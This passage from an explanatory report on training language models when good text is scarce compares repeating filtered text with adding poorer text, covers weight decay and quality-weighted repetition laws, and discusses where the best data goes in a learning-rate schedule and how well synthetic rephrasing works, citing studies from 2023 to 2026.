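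These estimates also depend on how a laboratory trains its model. The simplest way to get more from scarce text is to increase weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every step and makes the text harder to memorise. Kim, Kotha and colleagues had found that this kind of regularization helps. Lovelace and colleagues found that increasing weight decay from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the penalty constant P by about 70%.

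Xu and colleagues measured how much this helps a model with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens. They also tested diffusion language models, which learn by predicting randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides instead of always predicting the next token.

| Type of model | Standard weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token model | 3.88 nats | 3.42 nats |
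| Diffusion model | 3.60 nats | 3.48 nats |

With standard weight decay, the diffusion model learned much more from the repeated text than the next-token model did. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) had reported the same advantage. Strong weight decay removed the advantage, and the results were similar for a smaller and a larger model. The loss given for a diffusion model is only an upper limit, so the last column doesn't show that the next-token model is better. But most of the reported advantage seems to have come from comparing diffusion models with next-token models that had too little weight decay.

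Random masking can still help an ordinary next-token model. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on each passage twice at every step, once as written and once with some of the earlier words hidden. Hiding words makes the model rely less on details that identify a particular document. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million unique tokens, the masking lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317 nats, even with strong weight decay. For a model with 72 million parameters, the loss fell by only about 0.006 nats.

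They estimate that masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, for datasets of 200 to 400 million tokens. If this held for the laboratory, its 15 trillion tokens would be worth about 19.5 trillion. But masking requires the model to process every passage twice, so it makes sense only when text is scarcer than compute.

Laboratories can also train several models separately and average their predictions (ensembling). Kim, Kotha and colleagues combined this with strong weight decay. According to Chai and Xiong, loss can keep falling with this combination as models grow, even when the text is fixed. But running several models for every answer would multiply the cost of serving users, and that cost was already a problem with GPT-4.5.

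Other methods help mainly when a laboratory repeats its text many times. Xue and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, helped their T5 models, though it needed careful tuning in larger ones. Most other standard ways of preventing overfitting did little. Chai and Xiong tried cutting the same text into different tokens on each pass, which lowered the loss after 8 or 16 passes but raised it slightly after 4 or fewer.

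Better training could therefore matter as much as the choice of formula. If strong weight decay reduced the extra loss from the laboratory's ten passes by 70%, the laboratory would get about 80% of the expected gain instead of 40%, even under Chai and Xiong's extra-loss formula. The evidence for that reduction comes from models with at most a billion parameters and 6 billion unique tokens, and the laboratory has 2,500 times as much text.

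## Repeating good text against adding worse text

After one pass over its 15 trillion good tokens, the laboratory needs 135 trillion more to complete its training run. It can go through the good text nine more times, or loosen its filter and add pages it used to reject. Both plans take the same compute. Since the laboratory can choose the better plan, a shortage of good text hurts it badly only if both plans work badly.

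### The break-even point

Under the 2023 formula for repeated text, ten passes are worth about 117 trillion effective tokens. If each poorer token is worth w, the two plans are equal when:

15 + (135 × w) = 117

w = 102 / 135 ≈ 0.76

Adding poorer text is better only if each poorer token is worth more than about three quarters of a good one. That threshold is lower in a run of 600 trillion tokens. The laboratory would need 40 passes over its 15 trillion good tokens, which would be worth about as much as 228 trillion good tokens seen once. If it instead made one pass and added 585 trillion poorer tokens, those would have to be worth more than the remaining 213 trillion, so each would need to be worth more than 213 / 585, or about 0.36, of a good token.

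| Passes over the good text | Poorer tokens needed instead | Break-even worth | Worth of a token in the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 trillion | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 135 trillion | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 585 trillion | 0.36 | 0.08 |

The last column falls faster than the break-even worth because the model learns less from later passes than from early ones. Combining repetition with poorer text can therefore beat either plan alone. Suppose a poorer token is worth 0.7 of a good one. Ten passes over the good text give 117 trillion effective tokens, and one pass plus 135 trillion poorer tokens gives 109.5 trillion. Six passes plus 60 trillion poorer tokens give 121 trillion.

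By the fortieth pass, a repeated token is worth so little that the laboratory would gain by replacing it with text worth a tenth as much as good text. Poorer text therefore becomes more attractive in longer runs, even if its worth never changes. The filtering experiments suggest that its worth also rises with compute, so a filtering threshold chosen from small trial runs can mislead for both reasons. Supply is also a problem, because 585 trillion tokens is more than twice the size of the raw DCLM pool.

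The break-even point also depends on the formula. Under Chai and Xiong's half-value result, ten passes count as about 82 trillion effective tokens, which lowers the break-even point to 0.50. Under their more pessimistic extra-loss formula, ten passes count as about 32 trillion, which lowers it to 0.13. That figure is probably too low.

### Ten passes over the best tenth

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared repeating good text with adding worse text, using real web pages. Their loosely filtered dataset was a copy of RefinedWeb, and their strictly filtered one was DCLM-Baseline, the highest-scoring tenth of the same pages. They trained models for either one pass over the looser dataset or up to ten passes over the stricter one, keeping the total number of tokens processed the same.

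The researchers repeated the comparison over several orders of magnitude of compute. Their largest model had 12.6 billion parameters and processed 252 billion tokens, which takes about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP. At every budget, ten passes over the stricter dataset gave a better average score on 22 language tasks, as long as the researchers increased weight decay. The advantage was larger on MMLU.

The table gives the largest model's scores on DCLM-Baseline, out of 100.

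| Passes | Standard weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With standard weight decay, a model trained on ten passes over the same text scored about six points lower than one trained on fresh text of the same quality. Doubling the weight decay closed more than half of that gap. Fang and colleagues recommend increasing weight decay roughly with the square root of the number of passes. That would mean roughly tripling it for ten passes, but doubling worked better in this experiment.

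This experiment closely resembles the laboratory's choice. The laboratory's good text also makes up a tenth of the text it needs. If it enlarges its model to 7.5 trillion parameters, it will train on 20 tokens per parameter, as Fang and colleagues did with their largest model. The result implies that the rejected nine tenths of RefinedWeb were less useful for training than the repeats that replaced them. But the laboratory's model would be about 600 times larger, and larger models may learn more from rejected pages.

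When Fang and colleagues measured the loss on C4, good and poor text lost value with repetition in much the same way across the three datasets they tested. The more strictly filtered dataset did better because it was so much better to begin with. Models trained on more tokens per parameter could also repeat it more times before it lost its advantage, which helps laboratories that overtrain. Making the model larger without adding tokens had the opposite effect.

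### Repeating some documents more than others

A laboratory doesn't have to repeat every good page equally often. DCLM-Baseline contains many near-copies of pages, because the DCLM team removed duplicates separately within each part of the collection. Fang and colleagues used these copies to find out which pages are worth repeating. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens chosen in different ways.

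A random selection scored 44.4. Removing all the duplicates before selecting at random lowered the score to 41.7, because pages with many copies are more likely to be selected when duplicates are left in, and those pages tend to be better. Keeping one copy of each page that had at least seven copies scored 45.8, even though this discarded more than 96% of the documents.

They then simulated a shortage by choosing the 138 billion tokens from a pool of only 280 billion, with as high a share of duplicates as the full collection. An unselected sample scored 34.1. Using every distinct page about three times raised the score to 40.4, and using better pages more often, up to five times each, raised it to 41.2. Unequal repetition did only slightly better than equal repetition, but DCLM-Baseline had already been strictly filtered. Fang and colleagues expect a larger advantage in collections where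 quality varies more.

They also found that duplicates become more common as a collection grows. About 33% of a smaller version of DCLM-Baseline consisted of near-duplicates, compared with 83% of a version made from 20 times as much of the crawl. A laboratory that extrapolates from a small sample will therefore overestimate how much unique text the whole archive contains.

Developers of open models have started to repeat some texts more than others. *K2-V2* (2025) describes using the number of copies of a web page in the crawl as a rough sign of its quality. The team repeated pages three times if the crawl had two to five copies, and up to ten times if it had more than a thousand. They chose these numbers by judgement and small experiments. The pages repeated ten times made up less than 0.01% of the training mixture.

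The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 3, whose largest version has 32 billion parameters, on a pretraining mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens in which higher-scoring web pages appear more often, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). The developers of another model adopted this method, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). They divided their web text into twenty quality tiers with equal numbers of tokens and set a repetition rate for each. They kept the top nine tiers, or 45% of the tokens. They kept this many because their final run was much longer than their largest trial run, and they expected it to need more variety.

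### A law that combines quality and repetition

To choose such repetition rates without trying each one, a laboratory needs a formula that covers quality and repetition together. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, propose one. They took 3.7 trillion tokens of English web text without duplicates, scored each page with two quality classifiers, and sorted the pages into six buckets from best to worst. They then estimated how much a model learns from each bucket:

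information = density × unique tokens × log K × (1 − e^(−λR / log K))

K is the total number of training tokens, and R is the number of times the model reads the bucket, including the first. Density is the amount a model can learn from each token in the bucket. λ controls how quickly repeats lose value, and it increases with model size. The loss falls as a power law in the total information from all six buckets.

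In their fit, each bucket had about 40% of the density of the one above it. This is the closest thing to a measurement of w, the worth of a poorer token. If the best tenth of the pages counts as good text, the fitted densities imply that an average token from the rest is worth about 0.14 of a good one. That is far below the thresholds of 0.76 and 0.50, and about equal to the most pessimistic threshold.

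The estimate is rough because Liu and colleagues assumed that density falls by the same proportion from each bucket to the next. They also calculated the loss from five question-answering tests instead of ordinary text. These tests favour the educational pages that the classifiers score highly, so the rejected pages might be more useful for other purposes.

They fitted the law to 27 runs, using models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The law then predicted the losses of models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 425 billion tokens, with an average error of 0.15%. When the larger models were trained on repeated text, a conventional scaling law fitted to the same small models predicted losses that were too low.

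Liu and colleagues used the law to search for the best mixture when the total supply is 500 billion tokens. The table shows how many times a 7-billion-parameter model would train on each part of the supply.

| Training tokens | Best 5% | Next 15% | Next 20% | Worst 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 6.6 times | 1.8 times | Almost unused | Almost unused |
| 500 billion | 9.9 times | 3.3 times | Almost unused | Almost unused |
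| 800 billion | 14.0 times | 4.6 times | 1.0 times | Almost unused |
| 1,000 billion | 15.8 times | 5.2 times | 2.1 times | Almost unused |

Even for the longest run, the best predicted strategy is to train on the best pages 16 times and leave more than half the supply almost unused. As runs get longer, this strategy repeats the best pages more often but also uses pages from further down the ranking. Larger models need fewer repeats. For 500 billion training tokens, the best number of passes over the top 5% falls from 12.4 for a model with 1.2 billion parameters to 9.9 for one with 7 billion.

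These mixtures are predictions. The team tested one optimized mixture on a model with 2.5 billion parameters, and it beat the standard mixtures in the comparison. On 25 other mixtures, predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.76, so the law is useful but imperfect for ranking mixtures. The search required each bucket to supply at least as many tokens as the next one down. This requirement may have influenced the results, since the top two shares are nearly equal in most of them.

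### When only some of the text is scarce

Laboratories rarely repeat all their training text. More often, they repeat a small, valuable collection, such as mathematics or text in a less common language, and mix it with plenty of ordinary web pages. Three studies from 2026 tested how many passes over the scarce text work best.

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models with 101 to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, they mixed 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with unlimited English text and measured the loss on new German text. The best number of passes over the German text rose with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20. The models could tolerate more repetition than when all the text repeats, apparently because the fresh English text limits memorization.

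Larger models did best with fewer passes over the German text because they memorized it sooner. They still reached a lower loss than small models before the repetition began to harm them. A wide range of passes gave almost the same result, especially for the smallest collections.

Sedova and colleagues also used DCLM pages to compare a strict filter with a looser one. The top 1% of their pages contained 26 million tokens. In runs of up to about 5 billion tokens, the top 5% gave the best results, but the top 10% did better in longer runs. After 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 nats with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%. Even if the top 1% supplied only a tenth of the training tokens, the model had read it about 115 times by then. The experiment is strong evidence against extreme repetition but isn't evidence against ten passes.

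Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about model size in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*. They increased the training text in proportion to the model's size, keeping more than 100 tokens per parameter. The scarce text was computer code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical writing, and its unique tokens amounted to between 2.5% and 10% of the run. They repeated this text up to seven times and filled the rest of the run with fresh web pages. The best number of passes was five or six for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text.

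These numbers rose slightly with model size and hardly changed with the amount of scarce text. They depended most on how predictable the text was. Models reached a lower loss on mathematics than on the other subjects, and they could train on it more times. Li and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model in which repetition helps the learner find real patterns but also makes it fit random details. Predictable text contains fewer random details, so the harm starts later.

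They then held the total number of tokens from each subject constant, so that more passes meant fewer unique tokens. Four passes over a quarter as much mathematics text were almost as good as one pass over fresh text. With Wikipedia, the loss rose clearly after two passes. The harm was mostly limited to the repeated subject. Repeating mathematics, for example, hardly affected the loss on news or scientific papers.

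In most of these runs, Li and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a brief warm-up. When they lowered it during training, as laboratories normally do, repetition became harmful after fewer passes. The best numbers of passes they report may therefore be somewhat too high for a commercial run.

Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, kept the scarce text at 100 million tokens for every model. Counting repeats, this text made up 80% of the training tokens, so more passes also meant a longer run with more fresh web text. For text based on Wikipedia, the best number of passes fell from 48 at 35 million parameters to 32 at 50 million and 24 at 80 million.

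Wang and Kanamori also tested a 520-million-parameter model on a collection of formal mathematics and code. Eight passes gave a loss about 0.52 nats lower than 16 passes, with half the compute. Copying the best number of passes from the 80-million-parameter model to the 520-million-parameter one would have made the loss 0.85 nats too high for medical papers and 2.49 nats too high for court decisions. They avoided this by measuring how the loss curves changed across several small models and using the trend to choose three numbers of passes to try on the large one.

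| Study | What stays fixed as the model grows | Best number of passes | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Total supply and length of run | About 7 to 16 for the best 5%, at 7 billion parameters | Fewer passes |
| Sedova and colleagues | Amount of scarce text | Up to 15 to 20 | Fewer passes |
| Li and colleagues | Training tokens per parameter | 3 to 6 | Slightly more passes |
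| Wang and Kanamori | Amount of scarce text | 8 to 48 | Usually fewer passes |

The studies disagree about model size because their experiments were designed differently. As Chai and Xiong also found, larger models tolerate fewer passes only when their supply of unique text doesn't grow with them. A laboratory that has run out of good text is in that situation, so it cannot assume that ten passes will suit a larger model because they suited a smaller one.

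The high and low numbers in the table don't transfer directly to the laboratory's run. Wang and Kanamori's largest model had about one token of scarce text for every five parameters, while the laboratory has 20 tokens per parameter with its 750-billion-parameter model, or two with the larger one. In the last three studies, "best" also meant the lowest loss on the scarce kind of text, and a laboratory that wants a good general model might choose fewer passes and more variety.

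### How unfiltered text can still win in the end

Fang and colleagues concluded that filtering remains worthwhile as models grow, but Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered web text eventually beats filtered text. Both can be right, because Fang's team compared datasets at limited compute, while Mohri's team looked for the lowest loss each dataset could reach with any amount of compute.

Mohri and colleagues say the experiments by Fang and colleagues fall in the low-compute range, where filtering also did better in the Mohri group's tests. Unfiltered text did better only after much more repetition. The RefinedWeb rules would have left about 1.3 billion tokens of the Mohri group's 10-billion-token sample. Unfiltered text needed 100 billion tokens of training to do better, which would have been 77 passes over the filtered text.

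Fang and colleagues stopped at ten passes but expected a similar result with more. They wrote that if text became much scarcer than compute, a few passes over RefinedWeb would probably beat many passes over DCLM-Baseline. They also compared benchmark scores, which tend to reward strict filtering, while Mohri and colleagues mainly compared losses.

Between a strict filter and no filter, the best choice probably loosens gradually. For the pages left by the RefinedWeb rules, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* predicts that the best share to keep rises from the top 3% to only the top 10% at 10²³ FLOP. The steeper rise to 30% came from another collection, Nemotron-CC. The fitted formula for the RefinedWeb pages is:

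best share, in percent = 0.006 × C^0.14

C is the training compute in FLOP. If this trend continued, the best share would be about a third at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and would reach 100% at around 10³⁰. Mohri and colleagues also estimated that even the RefinedWeb rules stop helping at on the order of 10³⁰ FLOP. The agreement may be partly luck, because that is far beyond any run in the study, and rounding in the exponent alone could move the 100% point by a factor of ten either way.

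Today's largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Mohri and colleagues' estimate. That is well within the range of limited compute, so a laboratory running at that scale should still filter its text and repeat the best of it. This conclusion is an extrapolation, because Fang and colleagues' largest direct comparison used about 26,000 times less compute.

Such a run may not need much repetition yet. At 20 tokens per parameter, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP can train a model with about 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens. A laboratory with 15 trillion good tokens would need fewer than three passes over them, and that much repetition did little harm in almost every experiment. If it used the same compute to overtrain a smaller model at 200 tokens per parameter, it would need about 129 trillion tokens, or nearly nine passes. At that level of repetition, the choice between repeated and poorer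 text matters much more, and estimates of the break-even worth disagree most.

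## Where in a training run the best text goes

How much a model learns from a mixture of good and poor text also depends on the order of the text in training. Laboratories can choose this order regardless of when they acquired each source, because each new model starts from scratch. For example, a laboratory can save a book it has owned for years for the last day of training.

Many laboratories now begin pretraining with ordinary web pages and keep much of their best text for the last part, which they call annealing or mid-training. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Phi-4 and GLM-4.5 among the models trained in stages this way.

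### Why the end of a run is different

The learning rate controls how far the model's parameters move after each batch of text. Part of each move improves the model's predictions in general, and part is noise from the particular documents in the batch. A higher learning rate speeds up progress but adds more noise. Labs therefore usually lower it towards the end of training, often almost to zero, so that the noise averages out.

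How far the learning rate falls during training makes a large difference. In *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025), a model with 610 million parameters was trained on 80 tokens per parameter while the learning rate fell steadily to zero. It reached a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per parameter with a learning rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak.

The end of a run also matters because models forget. Because of weight decay, each new update replaces a little of the older ones. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, use this formula for how much update i contributes to the final parameters:

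weight of update i = ηᵢ × λ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁ × λ) × … × (1 − η_T × λ)

Here η is the learning rate at each step, λ is the strength of weight decay, and T is the last step. A late update gets more weight because weight decay has fewer steps left to shrink it, but less weight if the learning rate has already fallen.

The table compares a constant learning rate with one that falls steadily to zero over the last 10,000 steps. In both cases, η × λ is 0.0002 at the full learning rate. A weight of 1 means a full-sized update that no later step has shrunk.

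| Steps before the end | Constant rate | Falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 7,000 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The last text in a training run has the most influence if the learning rate is constant. If the learning rate falls during the run, the most influential text comes about 7,000 steps before the end, and the last few batches hardly matter.

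Bergsma and colleagues tested whether this reasoning could predict the best place for good text. They gave a trained model its own training text again, in the original order, and measured where its loss was lowest. Then they trained new models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, inserting 5 billion tokens rich in computer code at one of ten positions. The models predicted new code best when the code-rich text came where the first model's loss had been lowest. When the learning rate dropped sharply after 70% of the run, the best position was before the drop.

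### Early results

In *Maximize Your Data's Potential* (2024), Feng, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA measured the effect of data order by training two 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, with the same overall share of each source. They shuffled all the text for one model. For the other, they saved a mixture with more mathematics and only the best web pages for the last 40% of training.

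| Test | Shuffled | Best text last |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56.5 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning tests | 59.7 | 60.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 30.9 | 40.3 |
| Programming tests | 35.6 | 38.3 |
| Average over all tasks | 51.1 | 52.9 |

Almost all of the gain was in mathematics and programming. Some of it may have come from practice, because the second phase also contained exercises normally used to teach a model to follow instructions. The choice of text mattered more than its order. Weighting the sources by quality rather than by size had already raised the average by 6.0 points, while the new order added 1.7.

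Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that annealing on the practice problems that come with GSM8K and MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, improved the 8-billion-parameter model's results by 24.0% and 6.4% respectively. It made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta suggested that its largest model's reasoning was already strong enough without such specific training. Bergsma and colleagues argue that the timing of the annealing can also explain the result, because the final model retained little from that part of the run.

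Annealing may still be useful for large models despite the test's result. The mixture Meta actually used for annealing contained no benchmark practice problems, but it did contain other good mathematics and code.

### When the best text comes too late

Under the usual schedule, a laboratory saves its best text for the end of the run, when the training steps may be so small that the text hardly changes the model. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe this conflict in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*. If the laboratory in the earlier example saved its 15 trillion good tokens for the last tenth of its 150-trillion-token run and lowered the learning rate steadily to zero over that tenth, the model would train on half of them at less than half the full learning rate.

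Luo and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, with the pages either shuffled or sorted from lowest classifier score to highest. Sorting clearly lowered the loss on good held-out text when the learning rate was constant, but most of the advantage disappeared when the rate fell almost to zero.

As one remedy, they lowered the learning rate only to about 1/3 of its peak, instead of the usual 1/300. As another, they kept the rate constant and averaged the last six checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's parameters. Averaging cancels much of the noise, as small steps do, but lets the model keep learning from the best pages at the full learning rate.

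| Order of the text | End of training | Average on eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Rate falls almost to zero | 50.56 |
| Worst to best | Rate falls almost to zero | 50.34 |
| Shuffled | Constant rate, checkpoints averaged | 49.94 |
| Worst to best | Constant rate, checkpoints averaged | 50.95 |

Sorting and averaging helped only when used together, and the gain over the usual method was 0.39 points. The gain was larger in an experiment closer to commercial practice, with 29 billion tokens of loosely filtered text followed by 5 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. Sorting both parts and averaging the checkpoints raised the average score by 1.20 points, while sorting only the DCLM-Baseline part didn't help. The best gain, 1.64 points, came from combining averaging with a milder fall in the learning rate.

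These gains are small and depend on how the pages are scored. When the team sorted pages with a different classifier, a constant learning rate with averaging gave a slightly lower average score than the usual falling rate, but it did better on the four tests the team considered most reliable.

### Changing the schedule to suit the text

Later work supports the main point, that the best order depends on the learning rate. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* is based on more than 250 training runs. In one set, researchers trained a model with 630 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion that included a fixed amount of mathematics. The model learned more mathematics from having it early, mixed with web pages, if the learning rate fell throughout the second stage, but more from having it all at the end if the rate stayed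 constant.

The best results came from introducing the mathematics while the learning rate was still high and lowering the rate only near the end. For this model, it worked best to lower the rate over the last 40% of the mathematics stage if the text switched suddenly, or the last 20% if it switched gradually. But these schedules were chosen by the loss on mathematics. In many runs, the loss on web text rose as the loss on mathematics fell, so a laboratory that wants a general model might choose a different schedule.

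A laboratory can also change how much text it uses for each step. In *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the batches smaller when the good text began, so the model took more steps over the same number of tokens. They enlarged the batches again at the end to average out the noise. For a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model mid-trained on 108 billion tokens, this raised the average score by 1.70 points over a standard schedule that lowers the learning rate at the end.

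Lowering the learning rate during pretraining may also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, a later stage of training on example answers. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if the rate had stayed constant during pretraining.

### What recent model reports describe

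According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), mid-training took 5% to 10% of the compute for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models. The first stage of training used mostly web pages. Mid-training, the second stage, drew more heavily on the best web pages, along with selected other sources and machine-written mathematics, while the learning rate fell steadily to zero. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, processed 6.06 trillion of its 6.6 trillion training tokens in the first stage.

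The next generation had a much shorter second stage. *Olmo 3* reports that the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in the first stage, then on 100 billion tokens of mainly code, mathematics and questions with answers in the second, called mid-training. The developers ran mid-training twice in parallel and merged the resulting models. They then used a final 100 billion tokens to train the model to handle long documents. They had collected 2 trillion tokens of specialised text for mid-training, so a lack of text wasn't what kept that stage short.

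In two 2026 reports on small models, developers adjusted the learning rate and the text together. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two learning-rate schedules, each with and without more selected text in the last 10% of training. The selected text helped when the learning rate stayed high until that point and then fell. When the rate fell throughout the run, adding the selected text lowered the score slightly. The developers suspect that the rate was too low by then for the model to adapt.

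*Puro-2B* (2026) used the remedy from Luo and colleagues more directly. It sorted the text within each source from worst to best, kept each source's share constant throughout training, held the learning rate constant at the end, and averaged late checkpoints.

Both models are much smaller than leading commercial ones, so it is unclear how much the largest laboratories could still gain from better timing.

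### Slowing within a run

Loss falls quickly at the start of a run and then more and more slowly. The slowdown can't come from using up the good text early, because the text is equally good throughout a shuffled run, and the best text comes last in a run with mid-training.

Much of the slowing is expected from the power law, and some of it comes from the learning rate. In the *Index SLM Technical Report*, the model whose learning rate stayed high had a higher loss for most of the run than the models whose rates fell earlier. When its rate fell, its loss dropped quickly and ended at almost the same value as theirs. A model can therefore make progress during a plateau in the middle of a run that shows up in the loss only when the learning rate falls. For the same reason, a sudden improvement during annealing doesn't prove that the new text is better, unless the laboratory compares it with the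 same fall in learning rate on ordinary text.

Differences between one generation of models and the next are harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues also trained their model on 15 trillion tokens instead of one trillion, again with the best text last, and its average score rose from 52.9 to 59.8. That is almost four doublings of the text, at an average of about 1.8 points each. Putting the best text last had added 1.7 points at a trillion tokens, about as much as one doubling, without any extra text or compute. The comparison is rough because the first doublings probably added more than the later ones, and the team didn't train a model on 15 trillion tokens of shuffled text.

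Saving the best text for the end of training gives a laboratory most of its gain only once. The first model trained this way may improve enough to hide a decline in the quality of the added web pages. The next model would gain little more from the ordering, so the same decline would be easier to see.

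## Rewriting text to stretch the supply

The laboratory in the example can reorder and repeat its 15 trillion good tokens, and it can also have a language model write new ones. Many developers already do this and call the result synthetic data.

### Rephrasing and writing from scratch

One way to make synthetic text is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites an existing document, perhaps as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. The other is to give the model only a topic and have it write from what it learned in training. Cosmopedia, an open collection of more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories, was an early large example of this second method.

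A model that rephrases a document can pass on facts it never learned, while a model writing from scratch can use only what it has learned or makes up. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026), for example, a model rewrote a page about the Delphi method, which the US military developed in the 1950s and 1960s, as a question about the method's origin followed by the answer.

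Rephrasing may also work better than repetition. A model that sees the same page ten times can lower its loss by memorising the wording, which doesn't help it predict other pages. If it sees ten rephrased versions instead, memorising one does little to help it predict the next, but knowing the facts still helps. This advantage could shrink as models improve, because Kazdan and colleagues found that stronger models respond more to a page's meaning than to its wording.

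### Rewrites compared with repeats

The Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared the two while developing the trillion-parameter model described in *Kimi K2* (2025). The team trained an early version of the model on encyclopedia text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
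| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94% |

Training on ten rewrites of the text scored about 5 points higher than repeating the original ten times. Repeating a single rewrite ten times scored 3.6 points higher than repeating the original, so most of the gain came from something other than variety. The new wording may have been clearer, or closer to the style of the questions. The team didn't compare rewrites with fresh text, so its result can't be converted into effective tokens. It rewrote each of its other large knowledge collections at most twice.

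Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how far rewriting stretches a supply of text. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With careful repetition and weight decay, the best loss they could reach on new web pages was 3.55 nats. They then had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrite every page up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia, and mixed the rewrites with the real pages. The loss fell to 3.41 nats and levelled off. They estimated that they would have needed 1.48 times as much real text to match this with repetition alone.

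Joining all the versions of a page into one long document raised the figure to 1.64. The best method kept the original page but inserted machine-written explanations of how each part led to the next. This was worth 1.80 times as much real text, and the gains showed less sign of levelling off.

Yu and Xiong report much larger gains. They trained models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters on 0.4 to 4 billion real tokens. They used reinforcement learning to improve the rewriter, rewarding it for writing well, staying faithful to the source, and producing text that was useful to the model being trained. Whenever that model stopped improving, they updated the rewriter to focus on what the model had not yet learned. This gave 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as plain repetition in four of five settings, and 8.6 times as many in the fifth.

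However, Yu and Xiong calculated effective tokens from average accuracy on nine benchmarks, not from loss. Their two largest models did better with rewritten text than with the same amount of fresh web text. A larger supply of text can't explain this result, because the fresh text was not scarce. The rewritten text probably suited the benchmarks better than ordinary web pages do. The figures from Kim and colleagues are therefore a better guide to how far rewriting can replace missing web text, at least for small models.

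### Mixing rewritten and real text

In a much larger Meta study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared unfiltered Common Crawl pages with rewritten pages and with textbook chapters that a model wrote from keywords, and measured the loss on varied held-out text.

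Models trained only on rewritten pages did no better than models trained on original web text. But models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster in longer runs. Textbook chapters alone gave a clearly higher loss. A mixture with one third textbooks beat plain web text, but only after about 20 billion tokens.

The speedup is weaker evidence about scarcity than it seems, because the web text was unfiltered and rewriting it partly served as a quality filter. A laboratory that already filters strictly should expect a smaller benefit. Kang and colleagues also found that larger models did less well with a high share of rewritten text, and that the best share was usually about 30%.

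### How much the source text matters

The best-known claim that synthetic text can overcome the shortage comes from *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025), a paper from DatologyAI, which sells data curation. The company trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Half of each mixture was good web text, and the other half varied.

| Other half of the mixture | Average accuracy on 14 tests |
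|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 45.6% |
| Ordinary web pages, rewritten | 48.6% |
| Good web pages, rewritten | 49.2% |
| The company's full method | 50.4% |

Good source text helped by only 0.6 points over ordinary pages. The company's full method, which rewrites pages in many formats and styles, added another 1.2 points.

Maini and colleagues also simulated a shortage. A model trained on 10 billion tokens repeated twice scored 45.5%, while one trained on 20 billion fresh tokens scored 46.2%. The full method scored well above both, at 50.4%, and they concluded that it could break through the "data wall". But the shortage lowered the score by only 0.7 points, so most of the method's advantage must have come from producing text that suited the tests better, which would have helped even with plenty of fresh pages.

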